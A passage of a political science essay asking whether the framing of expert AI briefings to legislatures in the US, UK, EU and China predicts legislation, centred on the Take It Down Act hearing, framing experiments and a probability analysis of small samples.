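| Main subjects | Loss of control, biological weapons, whether near-term harms matter more | Military funding, faster purchasing, "big bets" on AI |
| Main frame | Catastrophic risk | Competition |

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's office, lists sceptics as well as people who fear catastrophe, so the guests could debate how the forum framed AI. Some thought that addressing discrimination and disinformation now would also prevent larger disasters later. Others asked whether alarm about AI was sincere or a way to get rules that would keep competitors out.

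Miller considered the ninth forum perhaps the least balanced of the series, with two civil liberties groups and one union among many technology and defence companies. Many of these companies wanted the government to buy more AI and, according to the former defence official Michèle Flournoy, to become a better customer. Guests spent little time on whether the government should expand military AI at all, though Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected to spending billions of dollars on something the government was not sure about.

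Schumer introduced the competition frame before anyone else spoke, so the guest list did not create it, but the list did limit who could dispute it. Biggs argued that people should be involved in every national security decision, yet no guest specialised in whether people can keep control of very capable systems. Bengio and Russell, who do specialise in this, had spoken to the same hosts that morning. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts who attended any part of that session on catastrophe, while more than 65 came to hear the chief executives in September.

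## Does framing predict legislation?

The table compares what each expert asked for with what the legislature then did, which is one way to see whether framing matters. Witnesses disagreed in the British inquiries and the European special committee, so for those the table gives the committee's own frame and remedy. It omits the Senate's AI Insight Forums because their nine sessions used several frames.

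| Briefing | Main frame | Main remedy requested | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan Tieniu's lecture, China, 2018 | Competition | Technology that China controls, and research towards AI laws | No AI Law; a general article on AI in a 2025 amendment |
| Sun Ninghui's lecture, China, 2024 | Sovereignty | A faster AI Law | Dropped from the cabinet's 2025 plan; no bill submitted |
| European Parliament special committee, 2020–22 | Competition | A programme to make Europe a global leader | Non-binding resolution |
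| Max Tegmark at the European Parliament, 2022 | Unclear, perhaps catastrophic risk | General-purpose systems in the AI Act | Enacted in 2024 |
| House of Lords inquiry, 2023–24 | Opportunity | Money for computing and skills, with tests for the riskiest models | No bill |
| Senate hearing, July 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Licences and mandatory tests | One-page framework; no licensing bill |
| Senate field hearing in Dallas, June 2024 | Present harms | A crime of publishing sexual deepfakes, and a duty to remove them | Enacted in 2025 |
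| ControlAI's briefings, UK, 2024–26 | Catastrophic risk | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | No government bill |
| Senate Commerce hearing, May 2025 | Competition | One light federal framework in place of state laws | Ban on state laws passed the House; the Senate removed it |
| UK human rights committee, 2026 | Present harms | A general AI law and a single regulator | No government bill |
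| Private Senate briefing, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | An agency for AI like the one for medicines | Bill for an AI department and a ban on superintelligence unveiled |
| Senate hearing on rogue AI, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside tests, less computing for AI research | Related bills proposed; none enacted |

Two of the twelve main requests became law. One was made in one of the two present-harms briefings, and the other, Tegmark's, was the only one to become law from the ten other briefings.

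This count depends on some debatable choices. Tegmark's row could go under either frame, because his organisation worries about catastrophe but critics of biased AI wanted the same change. In 2025 Congress refused to override state laws but raised the tax credit for chip factories. Sam Altman had also wanted more of these factories, and if they count as the industry's main request, the competition frame would have a success.

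### The Take It Down Act

The testimony at the Dallas hearing matches a law more closely than any other testimony in the table. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, presided over the hearing on a university campus on 26 June 2024 and was the only senator there. The transcript, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025), lists three victims, the mother of one of them and two advocates as witnesses.

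Elliston Berry was 14 in October 2023, when a boy at her Texas school copied pictures of her and her friends from social media and used an AI app to turn them into fake nudes. He spread them through Snapchat accounts. Her mother, Anna McAdams, said everyone in the girls' social group had seen them within a day. The school board found nothing in its code of conduct that covered the offence. The boy got probation on a misdemeanour charge, and his record will be erased when he turns 18. Snapchat did not respond to the sheriff's warrant or the parents' requests, and removed the images only after eight and a half months, when Cruz's office contacted the company.

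Francesca Mani, from New Jersey, learned in the same month that classmates had made such images of her. She also told Cruz that AI was helping medicine and science, and that good laws would let people enjoy these benefits "without getting burned". Hollie Toups had spent more than ten years trying to get real images of herself off the internet.

The advocate Andrea Powell described a woman whose images had appeared at more than 800 web addresses. She cited an estimate that deepfake abuse had grown by 3,000 per cent since 2019, but did not explain how it was measured. Powell had 20 years' experience with survivors, but also a commercial interest as a founding partner of a company whose facial recognition software helps victims find such images.

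The testimony contained all four parts of a frame as Robert Entman defined it. The problem was fake images that spread faster than a victim could remove them. The causes were free apps, a lack of punishment and websites that ignored complaints. The witnesses condemned the makers as abusers, and their remedy was Cruz's bill. It would make it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, real or AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. Websites would have to remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against those that did not. The bill addressed McAdams's complaints about a boy who escaped punishment and a company that took eight and a half months to act.

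Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and 12 other senators had introduced the bill earlier that month, with seven sponsors from each party, so the hearing cannot have produced it. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, reports that a private meeting with Berry and McAdams in June 2024 motivated Cruz to introduce it. This is possible, because McAdams said she had met Cruz's office two weeks before the hearing, and he introduced the bill about a week before the hearing. But the bill was probably in preparation before that meeting, since it already had 14 sponsors when it was introduced and more than 40 supporting organisations by the hearing.

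The testimony may have helped the bill pass. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in July, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears Commerce Committee*. The Senate passed it in December without a recorded vote, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

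Nobody testified against the bill in Dallas, although civil liberties groups warned that a website with 48 hours to decide would delete lawful pictures and journalism instead of checking each complaint. The removal duty took effect a year after Trump signed the law. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. By September it was telling the public how to report sites that missed the 48-hour deadline (Hays Post, *FTC*, 2026).

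### What framing does to attention

Cruz picked the witnesses in Dallas, so the hearing cannot show what effect their frame had by itself. A researcher can solve this problem by randomly assigning what each legislator hears. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe such an experiment in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, each of whom received one of six versions.

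Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only background on the think tank. Every email also invited the reader to an online seminar about AI. Schiff and Schiff counted who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who registered for or attended the seminar.

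Legislators who were emailed a story responded 30 per cent more often than those who were emailed only the background, which would raise a response rate of 10 per cent to 13 per cent. Expert information worked about as well as a story. Emails about ethics and social harm did no worse than emails about the economy and China in both parties. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any AI law, or if their legislature had more staff and money and so less need of outside help.

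Because the emails went out at random, the extra clicks almost certainly came from their content. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that framing an AI briefing has any effect on lawmakers. But clicking carries no political risk, unlike voting, which can anger a party leader or a donor. Legislators also responded equally to the two kinds of framing, which suggests that neither works better. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when most legislators had no party line on AI to follow.

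Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers behind the experiment, followed Congress over time in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to sort them into three frames, and one text could belong to several. His "innovation" frame is close to the opportunity frame. His "ethics" frame covers mostly present harms, such as bias and lost privacy, but also safety. His "competition" frame is about China.

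Schiff then tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. His statistical models account for each series' own trend, because two rising series will look related even if neither affects the other. The table gives the change in Congress's tweets when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual weekly variation. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the two were unrelated.

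| Tweets counted | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets by Congress | Increase | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All about AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation frame | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics frame | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition frame | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

Congress's tweets seemed to follow the public's on AI in general and on innovation, but there was no clear link on ethics or competition. The influence ran mostly from the public to Congress, because a similar rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4 per cent more public ones. A second model, which included the press and looked at effects over later weeks, gave similar results. Schiff warns that the links don't prove cause, since an outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet. People who tweet with #AI are also unlikely to be representative of voters. On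 ethics and competition, Congress averaged two tweets a week or fewer, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

In those three years, the share of Congress members' own AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, more than the share that used the innovation frame. If framing predicted legislation, a law against biased algorithms should have been the most likely result. The best-known proposal for one, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, never reached a vote. The main AI law of that Congress, passed as part of a defence bill at the start of 2021, coordinated federal research. One law is a weak test, but this one went against the trend in members' tweets.

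### Chairs choose witnesses who agree with them

A chair who already wants a law can invite witnesses who will recommend it. This fits the Dallas hearing and Cruz's competition hearing of May 2025 well. Yet the Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously, while the Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws. Cruz's choice of witnesses explains why the testimony matched the bill in both cases, but not why only one measure passed.

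Chairs also choose different people at different stages. Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, examined about 61,000 congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 and identified 22,747 appearances by researchers from leading universities. They spoke at 21 per cent of hearings. Dye compared a summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier ones on the same broad topic and measured novelty in three ways:

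- how many words had never appeared in the earlier summaries;
- how often the other words had appeared before;
- how far the meaning had moved from that of recent hearings, according to a language model that places similar passages close together.

Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when a subject was new, by all three measures of novelty. Their share rose by about one percentage point with each additional new word, and it was about six points higher at hearings of fairly high novelty in meaning than at those of fairly low novelty. Dye's predictions describe the House science committee, so the rise may be smaller in committees that seldom invite professors. Think tanks and federal agencies had smaller shares at the more novel hearings. Dye's explanation is that universities reward original research whether or not politicians want it, while think tanks and agencies wait until a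 subject is clearly in demand.

Dye also found that the odds of a witness being an academic were about 30 per cent lower at hearings on a bill. The catastrophic-risk frame could therefore look ineffective simply because professors often present it, and they tend to testify years before a subject is ready for legislation. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned of catastrophe in July 2023, when the subcommittee had only a plan for a law, while the victims in Dallas spoke about a finished bill. A fair comparison would set early hearings against other early hearings.

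### Events move both testimony and bills

A shocking event can prompt both testimony and a bill, so the two could match even if the witnesses persuaded nobody. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, for instance, came before both Josh Hawley's hearing and several proposals on AI agents. At the Dallas hearing, Powell mentioned the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that had spread widely five months earlier, in January 2024. At a later hearing, transcribed by Lima-Strong, a senator said reports of child exploitation involving generative AI had risen 1,325 per cent in one year.

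Timing can sometimes help distinguish an expert's influence from that of an event. Tegmark's request came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted it, though it may well have determined whether lawmakers acted. Experts often propose a remedy long before an event makes it urgent and lawmakers start listening. The expert can then affect what the law contains even if the event affects when it passes. A study that records only whether a law passed would attribute the result entirely to the event.

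### Party control and veto points

Legislation has to survive several of what political scientists call veto points, stages at which a few people can stop it. Examples are a single senator's objection, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, British ministers' control of the Commons agenda and the Party leadership in China. A persuasive frame does little if the person at the veto point has another reason to refuse.

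*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines four cases of early AI law in American states. In Colorado in 2021, supporters presented a bill on insurance pricing as a way to stop racial discrimination. Twelve civil rights and consumer groups spoke for it, and ten insurance associations and other business witnesses spoke against it. The vote split along party lines, and the bill became law because Democrats controlled the legislature. In a divided legislature, the same frame might have killed the bill by losing Republican votes.

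Supporters of a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. A Republican committee member denied this, and a defence lawyers' group called the worry theoretical. The sponsor, also a Republican, then emphasised the software's secrecy, saying that nobody could see how it weighed each factor. The bill passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously.

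The new frame may not have won the votes, because the sponsor also accepted an amendment that removed the duty to show that the software was free of bias. Legislators may have voted for the weaker bill instead. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when software helps release people without bail, had also helped write the bill. Its support would have appealed to Republicans whatever the frame.

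Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2 per cent of those invited. Among these, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties were further apart on formal government regulation, which 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans supported. A frame can therefore convince both parties that there is a problem without winning their support for regulation. The sample is small, and the legislators who responded were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The four cases also all ended in a law, so they cannot show which frames are associated with bills that fail.

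### Narrow bills pass more easily

The Take It Down Act bans one practice that hardly anybody defends. Narrow British and European rules against sexual deepfakes also became law, apparently without a hearing like the one in Dallas. The UK human rights committee's much broader proposal, also based on present harms, has not led to a government bill.

A narrow subject isn't enough either, as bills with similar subjects and framing have fared differently. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let deepfake victims sue, passed the Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* describes another bill, which would create a way to report deepfakes for removal. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it after several senators raised free speech concerns, which they expected to resolve before the full Senate voted.

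Narrowness also may not be a separate explanation from framing, because the frame helps determine how broad a remedy is. A girl whose classmates made fake images of her can ask for those images to be taken down, while someone who fears that people will lose control of AI has to ask for rules on the largest companies' most valuable work. If present-harms bills pass because they are narrower, the frame still mattered because it suggested the narrower remedy. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need broad bills under the present-harms frame and narrow ones under the catastrophic-risk frame. The human rights committee's proposal is an example of the first kind. The Kill Switch Act comes close to the second, but Congress has not passed it.

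### How easily chance produces a pattern

Even without rival explanations, framing and legislation can match by luck when there are only a few cases. Suppose a researcher has seven briefings, three that use the present-harms frame and four that use other frames. Three of the seven lead to laws, and they are exactly the three that use the present-harms frame.

If framing made no difference, any three of the seven briefings would be equally likely to lead to laws. There are (7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 ways to choose three, and only one is the perfect match, so its probability is 1/35, or about 3 per cent. Many researchers treat anything below 5 per cent as evidence that a result isn't luck.

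If one present-harms briefing had led to no law and one of the other four briefings had led to one, two of the three laws would still match the frame. There are 3 ways to choose the two matching laws and 4 ways to choose the third, which makes 12 arrangements. Adding the perfect match gives 13 of the 35 possible arrangements, so the chance of a match at least this good is about 37 per cent.

| Laws that came from the three present-harms briefings | Arrangements | Probability if framing makes no difference |
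|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 12 | 34.3% |
| 1 | 18 | 51.4% |
| 0 | 4 | 11.4% |

Swapping two outcomes therefore turns apparently good evidence into almost none. A reasonable person could easily make such a change, given Tegmark's unclear frame and the split result of the May 2025 hearing. A researcher who tries several ways of sorting the cases also has several chances to find a perfect match by luck. With five independent attempts, the probability of at least one would be 1 − (34/35)^5, or about 13 per cent. In practice the attempts would overlap, so the true probability would be lower, but still above the 3 per cent for a single attempt.

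The same method works on the twelve real briefings, of which two used the present-harms frame and two led to the laws the speakers had requested. If framing made no difference, there would be a 32 per cent chance (21/66) that at least one of those laws followed a present-harms briefing. The record so far is therefore consistent with luck.

Three of the twelve briefings or reports date from September 2026, so legislatures have had less than three months to act on them. Without these three, the present-harms frame has a 100 per cent success rate, but that rate rests on one case, the Dallas hearing. Two of the nine remaining briefings were followed by laws, so a briefing picked at random, whatever its frame, would have a 22 per cent chance of being followed by one.

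A match that was too good for chance would still leave the other explanations standing.

### What a better test needs

A good test needs many more hearings. Suppose 10 per cent of hearings under most frames lead to the law that the witnesses requested, compared with 20 per cent under the present-harms frame. A researcher would need about 200 hearings of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and far more to detect a smaller one. AI alone has not had that many hearings, so the test would have to include earlier technologies, such as the internet and biotechnology.

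Much of the data needed to test whether framing predicts legislation already exists. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains records of 32,697 congressional hearings from 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. It standardises committee names and lists bills and witnesses, which would help link testimony to later votes. The collection ends before the Dallas hearing and the hearings of 2025 and 2026, so researchers would have to add those.

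Nobody can read thousands of transcripts of more than 30,000 words each and judge them consistently. Hiray and colleagues trained language models to classify attitudes to fossil fuels, using 1,000 sentences that two people had labelled separately, with a third settling disagreements. A similar method could sort testimony about AI by frame. Irani, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, applied a related tool to hearings from 2005 to 2023. The tool finds arguments and groups similar ones. It detected arguments correctly 89 per cent of the time in formal text and 76 per cent in informal text. Such errors would be tolerable if they affected all frames equally, but researchers would have to check this by hand.

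The coders who label the frames should not know what happened to the bill. A coder who knows that the Take It Down Act passed may see more focus on present harms in its witnesses' testimony. Coders should therefore work from transcripts without dates, senators' names or bill numbers, using definitions the researchers wrote beforehand. Two coders should judge each text separately, so others can see how often they disagree.

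Researchers should also label each witness separately, since a panel may contain several frames, and one statement can mention two. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, argued in *Janet Haven Statement*, published by Schumer's office, that dealing with AI's theoretical future risks "begins with addressing the ways AI is harming Americans now". A program that counted keywords might record this as a warning about the future, although she was asking senators to start with present harms.

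Researchers testing whether framing predicts legislation would need to track outcomes for years. The Take It Down Act became law almost 11 months after the Dallas hearing, but the European Parliament approved the final AI Act two years after Tegmark spoke, so a study that stopped after one year would record his request as a failure. Researchers would also have to include bills that died and requests that never became bills, because a sample of enacted laws leaves out every frame that failed. They should compare hearings at the same stage and on bills of similar breadth, and account for party control, recent scandals and the chair's earlier positions.

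This approach will not work for China, where the Standing Committee holds only a handful of special lectures a year, across all subjects. Researchers would learn more from comparing successive drafts of a bill, if the authorities released them, because a lecturer's specific proposal might appear in one draft but not in the one before.

Experiments can settle the question of cause for at least part of the process. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with the political scientist Adam Zelizer, describes one in an unnamed Southern state legislature. Zelizer worked for a caucus there, prepared briefings on 16 real bills, and met about 75 legislators. He briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills, so he could compare support for a bill between those who had heard its briefing and those who had not.

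A researcher could extend this design to framing by giving some legislators the sovereignty case for an AI bill and others the present-harms case, then recording who sponsors the bill and how they vote. This would show whether a frame changes an individual's support, but not whether the bill becomes law, because the chair who decides whether it gets a vote may not be among the legislators briefed.
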